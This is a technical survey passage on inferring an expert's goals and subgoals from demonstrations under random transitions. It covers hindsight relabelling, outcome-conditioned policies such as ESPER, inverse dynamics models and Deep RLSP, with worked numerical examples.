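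In the main experiment, the learner had five demonstrations of a simulated car parking between two obstacles. It found two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it before reversing. After 1,250 practice episodes, a car trained on the resulting reward parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a reward learned without subgoals and 17% for copying the demonstrated actions. But the best success rates over all of training were 96.5% with subgoals and 95% without, so the subgoals mainly helped the car learn faster. They made a larger difference when the car couldn't observe its own speed.

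These results show that the subgoals were useful, but not that the driver had them in mind. Krishnan and colleagues provide a counterexample in which a player tilts a table to move a ball past obstacles. Each bounce changes the ball's movement abruptly, so the algorithm finds too many subgoals. Even so, the best score with these subgoals was 0.72, compared with 0.42 for a reward learned without them. This suggests that a bounce can be a useful landmark for a robot even if the player was trying to avoid it.

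### Learning to recognise a finished subgoal

*Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives the learner the states and actions from each demonstration, a description such as "collect wood, then craft a boat", and a model of the environment. The learner isn't told what the terms in the description mean or when each part of the task ended. For each term $v$, it learns a classifier $G_v(s)$ that estimates whether state $s$ completes the subgoal that $v$ names.

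The learner scores each action by how sensible it would be for someone working on subgoal $v$:

$$\mathrm{Rat}(s,v,a) = \frac{\exp(-\alpha J(s,v,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\alpha J(s,v,a'))}.$$

Here $J$ is the lowest cost of finishing the whole remaining task after taking the action, and $\alpha$ plays the part of the inverse temperature. Because $J$ covers the whole task, picking up wood for the boat on the way to an earlier subgoal doesn't look like a mistake. The score for a division of the trajectory is

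$$\sum_t \log \mathrm{Rat}(s_t,v_t,a_t) + \sum_{\text{switches } v \to v'} \big[\log G_v(s) + \log(1-G_{v'}(s))\big].$$

The second sum favours switches at states where the old subgoal is complete and the new one is not. Dynamic programming finds the best division by working backwards from the end, comparing the scores for keeping the current subgoal and for switching. The learner then adjusts the classifiers to raise the score and repeats the process. It also learns to score the correct description above mismatched ones.

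Repetition matters because every demonstration whose description mentions wood trains the same wood classifier. If someone happens to pass a river just before collecting wood in one demonstration, the river won't help to explain the others. But much of the information about the subgoals comes from the descriptions, which already list them and constrain their order.

Luo and colleagues tested the method in a grid world based on Minecraft, with 400 demonstrations for each task. A planner using the learned classifiers completed 99.6% of familiar tasks in new situations and 97.8% of tasks that combined the subgoals in new ways. A maximum entropy IRL method completed 36.5% and 1.8%, respectively. In a continuous environment with obstacles, the new method completed 82.0% and 78.2%. The comparison was uneven because the IRL method had to interpret the descriptions with a neural network, while the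 new method was given their structure. The comparison also measured success at planning, not whether the learner had divided the demonstrations correctly.

### Which scores allow for chance

The methods differ in whether they average over the possible results of an action.

| Method | Randomness in the tests | How the score treats chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Moves in the grids succeeded 85% of the time; taxis always went where drivers chose | Averages over possible next states |
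| Zhu and colleagues | Moves in the grid succeeded 90% of the time; the labyrinth model had no randomness | Averages over possible next states |
| Krishnan and colleagues | The parking car's steering shifted by 5° with probability 0.1 | Finds boundaries without scoring actions, then uses the maximum entropy formula for a deterministic world |
| Luo and colleagues | None | Assumes that each action has one certain result |

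A learner that uses a deterministic planner can infer a false subgoal from an expert's caution. Suppose the direct route across a frozen pond takes four steps, but there is a 30% chance of a fall that adds another ten. The expected length of this route is seven steps, while the path around the pond takes six. With $\alpha = 1$ and a reward of $-1$ per step, a learner that averages over the risk assigns a 73% probability to the expert going around. A learner whose planner ignores falls assigns only 12%, so it is likely to attribute the detour to a subgoal somewhere along the path. A careful expert will take the same detour on most runs, so more demonstrations will strengthen the false inference.

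Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a deterministic environment. They suggest using maximum causal entropy for stochastic environments, but did not test this.

### When recurrence misleads

People also pass through the same places because they have no alternative. Everyone who enters a building with one door uses that door, whatever their reason for entering. Several older methods are designed to find such bottlenecks. Krishnan and colleagues cite one by McGovern and Barto that builds subgoals from the states that successful policies visit often. This can help a machine learn a task, but it can't show that an expert cared about reaching those states.

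The missing evidence is how much more often the expert visits a place than they would without wanting to. In the drone calculation, each flight through the square multiplied the odds of a subgoal by 0.8/0.05, or 16. If a prevailing wind takes half of all flights through the square anyway, each flight multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the learner needs ten in a row before a subgoal becomes more likely than not. If the wind takes 80% of flights there, flights through the square are no evidence of a subgoal, however many there are. In either case, a learner that still assumed 5% would be 98% sure of the subgoal after three flights.

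Recorded actions can reveal the wind, as they can on a single run, if the pilot keeps steering away from the square. But a method that looks only for changes in movement may wrongly identify this steering as a boundary between subgoals, because the pilot's corrections will happen in roughly the same place on every flight.

Selecting demonstrations by their outcome can also make chance events recur across them. Suppose a drone can cross a ridge only when an updraught lifts it, which happens on two flights in ten. If the operator keeps only the recordings of flights that crossed, the updraught will appear in every one, even though the pilot couldn't have planned it.

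Conversely, a real subgoal may not recur in every demonstration. An expert with a 70% chance of reaching a subgoal in each demonstration will reach it in all of five demonstrations only 17% of the time, so a learner that required complete agreement would usually discard it. The expert tries to reach the subgoal more consistently than they succeed, which is another reason to compare actions as well as states.

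One way to test a suspected bottleneck is to change the environment. If someone opens a second door and the expert still uses the first, the first door probably mattered to the expert. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) uses interventions to learn which subgoals are prerequisites for others, but it studies a reinforcement learning agent rather than expert demonstrations. Even with interventions, the data may not reveal every prerequisite.

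Other methods choose subgoals for reasons unrelated to the expert's intentions. *Curricular Subgoals for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2023) places them at points on the expert's trajectory where the learning agent's uncertainty about the value of its actions rises sharply, so the subgoals mark what is difficult for the agent.

### Recent tests with random transitions

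Little work from 2025 or 2026 tests whether a learner can discover an expert's subgoals from demonstrations when transitions are random. The clearest example is the recurrent model by Sheng and colleagues, which needs known or estimated transition probabilities. In their five-by-five grid, moves succeeded 90% of the time. A simulated expert became more likely to give up each time it met a barrier, so its switching depended on a hidden count of past barriers. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted held-out behaviour nearly as well as their model.

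On the mouse labyrinth, the model's log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, a 2025 method by Ke and colleagues. If these are averages per move, the model typically assigned a probability of about 52% to the mouse's actual move, and SWIRL about 48%. But the model's network receives the current action before assigning an intention to that step, so a score based on those assignments would overstate how well the model predicts moves.

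The model also divided recordings of people operating a robot arm into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. The divisions are easy to interpret, but it is hard to call idling a goal, and the recordings don't test whether the model can tell an intended movement from a slip.

Related work has different aims. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers rewards that vary over time, and tests this on a grid world, a simulated lunar lander, and then mice. *NBDI* (2025) searches for good places to end reusable skills extracted from demonstrations, which need not be where the demonstrator completed a subgoal.

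## Working backward from the outcome to the goal

Some subgoal methods assume that an expert reached every place they tried to reach. Hindsight relabelling makes a similar assumption about a whole trajectory by treating the state where it ended as the goal. A learner that infers goals this way will mistake a chance outcome for the expert's goal whenever the expert misses, even with a complete record of the expert's actions.

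### What relabelling was built for

Hindsight relabelling began as a way for machines to learn from failures. A robot practising to reach different places fails at most of its early attempts, and it learns little from them if it earns a reward only for success. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, trace the technique to hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method by Andrychowicz and colleagues. After each attempt, the learner treats a state it actually reached as if it had been the goal. For example, if a robot arm tries to push a block to the left edge of a table but pushes it to the right edge, the attempt becomes an example of how to push a block to the right.

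The robot's engineers chose its original goal, so the new label doesn't mislead anyone about what the robot was trying to do. A learner watching an expert isn't told the expert's goal, so a label inferred from the outcome may be wrong about what the expert was trying to do.

### Relabelling as inverse reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, showed that the two uses share the same mathematics. Their learner has a set of possible tasks $\psi$, each with a prior probability $p(\psi)$ and a reward function $r_\psi$. It assumes that someone pursuing task $\psi$ produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability

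$$p(\tau \mid \psi) = \frac{e^{R_\psi(\tau)}}{Z(\psi)}\; p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $R_\psi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward, and dividing by $Z(\psi)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the transition probabilities cancel, and the posterior is

$$p(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\,\exp\big(R_\psi(\tau) - \log Z(\psi)\big).$$

Eysenbach and colleagues then looked for the best way to relabel a collection of trajectories with tasks. They chose the labels that make the joint distribution of trajectories and tasks as close as possible to the model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is the same formula, so the best relabelling is the posterior from inverse reinforcement learning.

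The term $\log Z(\psi)$ accounts for how easy it is to earn rewards on each task. Suppose one task gives a reward of 10 for any trajectory, while another gives 5 for reaching a particular square and 0 otherwise. If a trajectory produced by chance and random actions would reach the square 1% of the time, a trajectory that reaches it is about 60 times as likely under the second task, even though its reward is twice as large under the first. A learner that compared only the rewards would assign every trajectory to the first task. Eysenbach and colleagues produced this failure with a simulated cheetah by adding a constant to one task's reward.

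Ordinary relabelling follows from a reward of 0 for a trajectory that ends at the goal and minus infinity for one that ends anywhere else. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, every goal except the final state has a posterior probability of zero. The learner therefore infers with probability 1 that the expert intended to reach the final state. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this reward is rarely the measure of success people care about, and they use it mainly to show that relabelling extends to other kinds of task.

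### Where the certainty comes from

In the two-door example, the expert goes left and reaches door B. The unnormalised weight of this trajectory is $0.3 \times e^{-\infty} = 0$ if the goal is A and $0.3 \times e^0 = 0.3$ if the goal is B. Both goals have $Z = 1$, so the posterior for B is exactly 1, whereas the action likelihood gives 0.12. A learner that was 99.9% sure beforehand that the expert wanted A would still become certain of B.

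The mistake is in the trajectory model, the 2008 maximum entropy distribution, which again overestimates the probability of favorable chance outcomes. With a reward of 5, that model gave B a probability of 0.993. An infinite penalty for missing raises this to 1, because the model then predicts that an expert who wants A will always reach it.

The same problem affects two results that Eysenbach and colleagues derive. They equate $\log Z(\psi)$ with the highest sum of expected reward and entropy that a policy can achieve. This is generally true only if each action has only one possible result. For door A, $\log Z$ is 0, but every policy misses at least 30% of the time, so its expected reward is minus infinity.

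They also prove that relabelling never moves the data further from the model's distribution. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses a direction at random, and the learner labels each attempt with the door it reached. The relabelled data match the model perfectly, since in both, 70% of attempts for A go left and all reach A. But no policy could produce these data, so a perfect match is a poor guide to what someone who wants A should do.

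On six simulated goal-reaching tasks, policies learned at least as quickly with relabelling by inverse reinforcement learning as with the alternatives. On some tasks, using the final state as the label worked worse than choosing labels at random. One task, a navigation problem with obstacles, had random transitions. The researchers measured how well policies learned, not whether the labels matched anyone's intentions. They relabelled only half the data because relabelling all of it often worked worse than relabelling none.

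### Policies that condition on an outcome

A learner can make the same mistake without inferring a goal. An outcome-conditioned policy learns to predict which action someone took from the state and the trajectory's outcome, such as its final state or total reward. When an operator asks for an outcome, the policy chooses each action as often as it was taken from that state in trajectories with that outcome. Decision Transformer, a widely used method of this kind, conditions on total reward.

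In the two-door example, suppose someone produced the data by choosing left or right with equal probability. Among the attempts that reached A, 70% went left, so a policy conditioned on reaching A will go left 70% of the time. It will reach A in 58% of attempts, although always going left would reach it in 70%. If that person had gone left only 10% of the time, the policy would go left 21% of the time and reach A in only 38% of attempts.

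Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, each of which appears equally often in the data. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, but one of them pays 1 half the time and has an average payoff of −2.5. Of the trajectories that earned 1, two-thirds therefore took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. A policy asked for a payoff of 1 copies those proportions and earns

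$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average. More data would only estimate the same proportions more accurately, so even infinite data would not help. The policy has learned what winners did, but it has not seen how often the same action loses.

Reducing the transition noise helps only if the data contain enough good choices. If each direction in the two-door example led to the wrong door 1% of the time, a policy trained on random choices would go left 99% of the time when asked for A. But if the demonstrator had gone left only 1% of the time, half of the attempts that reached A would have gone right and ended up there by accident. A policy trained on those data would go left half the time and so reach A half the time, although always going left would reach it 99% of the time.

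Paster and colleagues prove when an outcome-conditioned policy can reliably achieve the outcome $z$ it is asked for. If $I(\tau)$ is the feature of the trajectory that the policy conditions on, the requirement is

$$p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\, I(\tau)=z) = p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Being told $z$ must not help someone who knows the history so far, including the latest action, predict the next state. The door that the expert reached fails this test because it reveals exactly how the step turned out. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that conditions on the whole history. An earlier draft omitted the second assumption, and another team found a counterexample.

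### Grouping trajectories by what the expert controls

The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, called ESPER, replaces the actual outcome with an average over trajectories in which people behaved similarly. A neural network first assigns each trajectory to a group $I(\tau)$. It is trained to minimise

$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I(\tau)) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t, I(\tau)).$$

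The first term rewards groups that help to predict people's actions. The second penalises groups that help to predict what happened next, since those groups would contain information about luck. A separate network keeps learning to predict the next state from the groups, so the grouping network has to keep removing any information that helps with that prediction. Without the first term, the grouping network could avoid the penalty by putting every trajectory in one group.

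ESPER then calculates the average total reward in each group and trains a policy to predict actions from the state and this average. In the gambling example, each group could contain all the trajectories that took a particular action. The trajectories that gambled and won would be labeled −2.5 instead of 1, and a policy given a target of 1 would always take the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared three methods on the gambling example and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. Half the data came from a player who put every piece in that column, a strategy that works only if the opponent fails to block. In 2048, a puzzle about combining numbered tiles, a new tile appears at random after each move. The highest possible average score on each task is 1.

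| Task | Conditions on actual total reward | ESPER | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The paper gives two figures for Decision Transformer in Connect Four, 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the results table. The lower figure is more plausible because a simpler network that also conditioned on total reward scored 0.24. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of the five million recorded steps didn't improve Decision Transformer, whereas ESPER came closer to its target scores.

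ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the transitions, and its training can be sensitive to its settings. Paster and colleagues tested it only with total reward as the outcome. They note that averages may be less suitable for other goals, such as images. It is hard to say what the average of several images would mean as a goal.

A learner can also infer the wrong goal after removing luck from the outcome. In the two-door example, trajectories that went left reached A 70% of the time, so a learner that took their most common outcome as the expert's goal would correctly infer A. But suppose going left leads to A 40% of the time and going right leads to A 20% of the time. Most trajectories that go left now end at B, so the same learner would infer B, even though going left is the better way to reach A. The action likelihood, with an inverse temperature of 5, gives A a probability of 0.73 because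 it compares going left with going right.

### How relabelling biases value estimates

Conservative Q-learning did well on the gambling example because it estimates an action's value by averaging over its results. Combining this kind of estimate with hindsight relabelling can bring luck back in. In *Goal-Conditioned Q-Learning as Knowledge Distillation*, Levine and Feizi (2022) explain that a learner can attach any goal $g$ to a stored transition, provided that

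$$\Pr(s' \mid s,a,g) \approx p(s' \mid s,a).$$

Among stored records that share a state, action and goal, each next state must appear about as often as it would follow that state and action in the environment. Levine and Feizi cite a 2021 result by Schroecker and Isbell that hindsight experience replay violates this condition when transitions are random. Because the method chooses goals that the learner reached, transitions that led to a goal are too common among the records for that goal.

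Suppose a robot practises with the two doors. Its engineers ask for each door equally often, but at first it chooses its direction at random. It stores every attempt once with the original goal and once with the door it reached. For every 100 attempts that go right, 50 have A as the original goal, and 15 of these succeed. Relabelling adds 30 attempts with A as the goal, all successful. The robot therefore estimates that going right leads to A with probability 45/80, or about 0.56, but the true probability is 0.3. Its estimate for going left is 0.875 instead of 0.7.

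The robot still prefers left, but the bias can reverse other choices. With the same storage method, a success probability of $p$ becomes $3p/(1+2p)$. A shortcut that works 60% of the time is worth 0.6 but would appear to be worth 0.82, so the robot would prefer it to a slow but certain route worth 0.8 after accounting for the delay.

These biased values also distort inferences about other people. If the robot watched an expert go left and used its own estimates to calculate the action likelihood, it would give A a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.88. This error is much smaller than the error from treating the final door as the goal, but more practice with the same relabelling wouldn't remove it.

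Zhang and Stadie explain why hindsight experience replay works partly by claiming that an action is "guaranteed to be optimal" for reaching the state that immediately follows it. This is true when each action has one certain result. With random transitions, someone can go left and reach B even though going right would have been a better way to get there.

In their experiments, estimating values worked better than copying relabelled actions, and combining the two made performance worse. Copying helped only when the learner restricted it to actions that seemed to bring the goal closer. However, their test for this compares the estimated distance to the goal before the action with the estimated distance from the state that actually followed, so if a gust happened to blow a drone towards the goal, the learner could still copy the pilot's bad command.

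### Learning about every goal from every transition

A learner can avoid this bias by choosing goals without looking at the outcome. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) update the values for every goal after every transition. In the two-door example, each attempt to go right counts for both doors, as a success for the one it reached and a failure for the other. The estimated chances of reaching A and B then approach the true values of 0.3 and 0.7.

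Updating each goal separately is too slow when there are many goals. Matthews and colleagues therefore use a network that takes a state and returns a value for every combination of goal and action at once. With 512 goals, this was only 34% slower than learning about one goal, and 264 times faster than relabelling each transition with every goal.

The method was tested on a version of Craftax, a game in which the learner explores, collects materials and makes tools. It performed better than hindsight experience replay on the version with 512 goals, but worse on a simpler version with 136. It also did poorly on some easy goals, because the network had to represent every goal at once. Training a second network on only the requested goal, with help from the first, fixed this. These comparisons varied the goals and algorithms, but not the amount of transition noise, so they don't show how much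 of the improvement came from avoiding the bias.

Like goal recognition, the method needs a finite list of goals. An observer could use the network's values to calculate how likely an expert's action is under each goal, although Matthews and colleagues use them only to train agents.

### Scoring an action by what usually follows

Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a version of relabelling that doesn't need the whole trajectory. Its posterior for a single state and action is

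$$q(\psi \mid s,a) \propto p(\psi)\,\exp\big(\tilde{Q}_\psi(s,a) - \log Z(\psi)\big),$$

where $\tilde{Q}_\psi(s,a)$ is the expected reward and entropy from that point on. Because it averages over what might follow, a lucky result no longer counts as a choice. In the two-door example, with a reward of 5 for the goal door, the posterior for A after "left" is 0.88, the same as from the action likelihood. The reward must be finite, however. If missing had a penalty of minus infinity, every action in the example would have a value of minus infinity, and the formula could not compare the goals.

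This version can also label an action with a goal that its trajectory never reached. Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with two trajectories that cross on a grid. At the start of one, their learner identifies the ends of both as likely goals, while ordinary relabelling uses only the end of that trajectory.

However, the formula differs from an action likelihood, which compares only the actions available in the current state. The formula instead uses a single number for each task, $Z(\psi)$, which the researchers estimate from a batch of different states and actions. The difference matters when luck has moved the expert closer to one of the goals.

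Suppose a gust blows a drone towards the southern of its two possible destinations, and the pilot then commands "north". The commands "north" and "south" now have values of 2 and 1 for a pilot heading north, and 3 and 4 for a pilot heading south. If the destinations have equal priors and equal values of $Z$, the formula gives the southern destination a probability of 73%, because the drone is close to it. An action likelihood with an inverse temperature of 1 instead gives the northern destination 73%, because the pilot is steering away from the south. The drone's position could be useful evidence for a learner that saw nothing else, but a learner that has seen all the earlier commands should not count the effect of the gust as further evidence.

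### Inferring a goal from practice

In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) train a robot to infer goals from its own practice. The robot repeatedly chooses a state it has seldom visited and tries to reach it, while a second network learns to infer the goal from the trajectory. After training, the robot watches one demonstration, infers the expert's goal, and uses its own policy to reach it.

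Wantlin and colleagues show why a learner should not assume that experts want to be wherever they spend the most time. Suppose an expert starts in one state and can either stay there or try to move to a second state, which is permanent once reached. Each attempt to move succeeds half the time. If each step counts half as much as the one before, an expert who always tries to move still spends two-thirds of the weighted time in the first state. An earlier method, the forward-backward representation, would therefore infer that the expert wanted to stay.

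Their proof that the new method infers goals correctly depends on the normalising term $Z$, which accounts for some goals being harder to reach than others, but the proof also uses the optimistic trajectory model. Suppose the expert tries to move once and fails, and that ending in the desired state is worth 5. Even with the normalising term, this model gives odds of 50 to 1 that the expert wanted to stay, although someone who wanted to stay had no reason to try to move. The action likelihood instead gives a probability of 0.92 that the expert wanted to move.

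Training could avoid this error, depending on which goals the network learns from. The stated objective uses the goals the robot was pursuing, so failed attempts keep their original goals. In the two-door example, a network trained this way on a robot that chooses with an inverse temperature of 5 would learn to give A a probability of 0.88 after "left", whichever door the robot reached. But the published pseudocode appears to take each goal from a later state in the same trajectory, as hindsight relabelling does. A network trained that way would learn where each action leads instead of what the robot was trying to do, and would infer B from a trajectory that reached B.

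The experiments don't show which of these happens. The method imitated experts better than the alternatives on simulated tasks such as moving an arm or a four-legged robot, but Wantlin and colleagues report no tests with noise added to the transitions. In three of the main environments, the robot can reach every goal and stay there, and using only the final state of a demonstration as the goal also gave high scores. The researchers also trained each type of policy from only one random seed, so the results don't show how much performance varies between training runs.

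## Inferring goals when actions were not recorded

A video of a drone's flight shows where the drone went but not what its pilot commanded. A learner with only the video must infer the commands from the drone's movements. The outcome of each action therefore becomes evidence about the goal, although it would be irrelevant if the action had been recorded.

In the two-door example, suppose the learner sees only that the expert arrived at door B. An expert who wants B arrives there with probability 0.88 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.65, and one who wants A arrives there with probability 0.35. The posterior for B is therefore 0.65.

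A learner might instead fill in the missing action. Someone who arrived at B probably went right (the probability is 0.7), so the learner writes down "right" and calculates as though it had seen the expert go that way. This gives B a probability of 0.88, which is too high because it ignores the 30% chance that the expert went left. The correct method considers both actions and weights the posterior for each by the probability of that action:

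$$0.7 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \times 0.12 = 0.65.$$

The error grows with repetition. If the expert makes three independent attempts and arrives at B each time, the learner who assumes each unrecorded action was "right" is 99.8% sure of B, when it should be 87% sure.

Even a learner who calculates correctly needs many more attempts when the actions were not recorded. Reaching an expected log-odds equivalent to 99 to 1 takes about three attempts with recorded actions and about 24 with only the arrivals. A more reliable expert would help only a little, because even someone who always goes right when they want B misses it 30% of the time. One arrival at B can therefore never justify more than 70% confidence that B is the goal.

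### Guessing the missing action

An inverse dynamics model estimates which action someone took, given the state before and the state after. Hutter and Hansen (2022), in *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models*, define it as

$$P(a \mid s,s') = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s,a')}.$$

This formula includes the policy $\pi$, so the probability of each action depends on who was acting. Someone who chooses a direction at random and arrives at B went right with probability 0.7, but someone who goes left 90% of the time and arrives at B went right with probability only 0.21. A model trained on the first person's movements would usually be wrong about which direction the second person chose when they reached B.

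This makes the problem circular, because the learner needs the expert's policy to infer the actions, and the policy depends on the goal the learner is trying to infer. The learner can resolve this by inferring the actions separately under each possible goal. If the expert wants A and arrives at B, the probability that it went left is 0.76. If it wants B and arrives there, the probability is 0.05. The learner can infer the action without the policy only when a single action could have produced the movement, as often happens in a deterministic environment.

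In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) use an inverse dynamics model to imitate an expert whose actions were not recorded. Ordinary behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the action an expert took in each state. In their version, the learner first acts at random and trains a neural network, the inverse dynamics model, to predict its own actions from pairs of successive states. It then uses this model to infer the most probable action at each step of the expert's trajectory, and trains a policy to copy those actions. The learner can also try out the new policy, use the results to improve the model, and repeat.

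Experiments compared the method with three others on four simulated tasks. Only the other methods were given the expert's actions. One of them was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. The new method balanced a pole as well as the expert did and made a four-legged robot run almost as well as GAIL did, but it was worse than the other methods at driving a car to a target. GAIL and one of the other two methods needed at least 40 times as much practice to match the new method's performance.

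Torabi and colleagues report no tests with noise added to the transitions, which would expose the problem with filling in the most probable action. Suppose an expert who wants door A always goes left, but reaches A in 70% of demonstrations and door B in the other 30%. The learner labels the first group "left" and the second "right", so its policy goes left 70% of the time and reaches A in only 58% of attempts.

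Repeating the procedure may not help. When the learner goes left 70% of the time, an arrival at B is equally likely to have followed either action, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. If the earlier random practice stays in the training data, "right" remains the more probable label and the policy never improves. A learner that kept both labels, weighted by their probabilities, would gradually approach the expert's policy of always going left.

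### When states are missing too

A recording may also skip some of the states. If every state is on record, the learner can infer several actions by applying the inverse dynamics model one step at a time, since

$$P(a,a' \mid s,s',s'') = P(a \mid s,s')\,P(a' \mid s',s'').$$

If the middle state is missing, the learner has to sum over the states it could have been, weighting each by its probability. A one-step inverse dynamics model doesn't contain those probabilities.

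A variant of an example by Hutter and Hansen shows what can go wrong. A drone in square 1 can stay there or move to square 2, and both commands always work. In square 2, the wind returns the drone to square 1 with probability $q$, whatever the pilot commands. The pilot chooses commands at random. The one-step model is the same for any $q$ between 0 and 1, because the drone's next square reveals the command given in square 1 but not the one given in square 2, where each command still has a probability of a half.

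Suppose the recording shows the drone in square 1 and then in square 1 again two steps later. The probability that the pilot first sent it to square 2 is $2q/(1+2q)$, which is 0.50 if $q$ is 0.5 but 0.64 if $q$ is 0.9. A learner with only the one-step model and the pilot's policy cannot determine which value is correct.

Hutter and Hansen prove when the one-step model and the policy together determine the transition probabilities. For each starting state, the probabilities of the next states form a table with a row for each action. The table's rank, meaning the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others, must equal the number of states. This requires at least as many actions as states, but a drone might have five commands and hundreds of possible squares.

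Adding a two-step inverse model is usually enough to determine the transition probabilities. The researchers found this to be true for randomly generated environments, and their algorithm recovered the probabilities on small grids with 24 states and five actions, even when moves were noisy. But they also constructed environments in which inverse models covering up to any fixed number of steps do not determine the model for one more step. They found no efficient method for the general case and conjecture that none exists.

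The policy also matters over several steps. In *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments*, Verma and Rao (2005) give an example with two routes to a goal. After the first route's opening move, one of two actions always reaches the goal and the other always misses it. After the second route's opening move, either action reaches the goal with a probability of, say, 0.6. A competent expert would take the first route. But a learner who sees only the start and the successful finish, and assumes every action was random, will give the second route a probability of 0.6/(0.5 + 0.6), or about 55%.

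Inverse models have the practical advantage that they can ignore whatever the agent can't control, provided that the agent's policy ignores those things too. A robot with a camera would need a very detailed forward model to predict the shape and colour of everything it might see next, whereas an inverse model only has to infer how the robot moved.

### Inferring the goal, states and actions together

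The maze learner built by Verma and Rao avoids committing itself to a particular action or state. Its graphical model, a diagram of which quantities depend directly on which others, has five variables at each step: the goal, the state, the action, the observation, and whether the teacher has reached the goal. The action depends on the goal and the state, and the observation depends only on the state. The learner sees the observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$ and adds up the probabilities of all the states and actions that could have produced them:

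$$P(g \mid o_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \sum_{s_{1:t},\,a_{1:t}} P(s_{1:t}, a_{1:t} \mid g)\, \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(o_k \mid s_k).$$

This extends the two-door calculation to many steps and unreliable observations. Belief propagation, a standard algorithm, computes the sum efficiently by passing partial results between neighbouring variables, much as the forward and backward terms do for subgoals.

In the maze, each possible wrong result of a move had a probability of 0.02, so a move with three possible wrong results went as intended 94% of the time. The learner saw the teacher in the correct square about 85% of the time and in a nearby one otherwise. It completed the unfinished demonstration and also followed a teacher in real time while part of the route was hidden. It chose each action by averaging its policies for the three goals, weighted by each goal's current probability. While the teacher was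 hidden, the learner kept moving towards squares where a goal was likely to be, and it caught up once the teacher was visible again.

These two demonstrations show that the calculation works, but not how accurate it would be with frequent slips. The researchers' planning experiments suggest that adding up the hidden possibilities matters more when there is more noise. One planner looked for the single most probable combination of actions and states that ended at the goal. The other looked for the actions most likely to reach the goal, adding up all the states they might pass through. With the noise at 0.02, their plans reached the goal with average probabilities of 0.619 and 0.633, respectively. With the noise at 0.1, the averages were 0.155 and 0.470.

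*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) found a similar pattern with noisy recordings. The learner is a robot that has to slip past a patrolling robot. It often cannot see the patroller from its hiding place, so it listens to the patroller's movement, which gets louder as the patroller approaches. The learner alternates between estimating the patroller's average features over all trajectories consistent with the sound and updating the reward function to match those averages. A simpler learner picks the most probable state and action at each moment, ignoring whether each pair could plausibly follow the previous one.

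In simulations, the advantage of averaging grew as the sound became noisier. With real robots, the averaging learner got past the patroller in seven of ten attempts, compared with four for the simpler learner and one for a robot that set off at a random time. With so few attempts, the difference between seven and four could easily be due to chance. The reward update also uses the maximum entropy formula for a deterministic world, although the expert in one simulation was a drone that carried out its intended action only 90% of the time.

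### Inferring a reward from a single state

A learner can sometimes infer what people want without watching them at all. If a robot enters a room where someone has lived for years and finds a vase intact, the person probably doesn't want it broken. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, build on a 2019 method by Shah and colleagues that makes this idea precise. The method assumes that the person chose actions by softmax choice for a reward with weights $\theta$. It then adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that could have ended in the observed state $s_0$:

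$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The learner looks for the weights that make this sum as large as possible. As with the two doors, an outcome is evidence of a preference only if someone with that preference would have been more likely to bring it about. Dynamic programming can add up all the possible pasts in a small grid world, but a realistic environment has far too many.

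Lindner and colleagues therefore sample possible pasts by simulating backwards from the observed state. This requires two learned models. The inverse policy estimates which action came just before a given state. The inverse environment dynamics model then estimates the previous state from that action and the state that followed. (An inverse dynamics model in the usual sense instead estimates the action from both states.) The full algorithm, called Deep RLSP, works as follows:

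1. Collect some experience of the environment, for example by acting at random. Use it to learn a set of features that summarise each state and to train the inverse environment dynamics model.
2. Train a policy for the current guess at the reward, and an inverse policy to match it.
3. Simulate backwards from the observed state for $T$ steps to get a possible past.
4. Start from the earliest state of that past and simulate forwards for $T$ steps with the current policy.
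5. Increase the reward for features that are more common in the backward simulations than in the forward ones, and reduce it for features that are less common.
6. Repeat from step 2, starting with $T=1$ and making it longer as the two sets of simulations come to agree.

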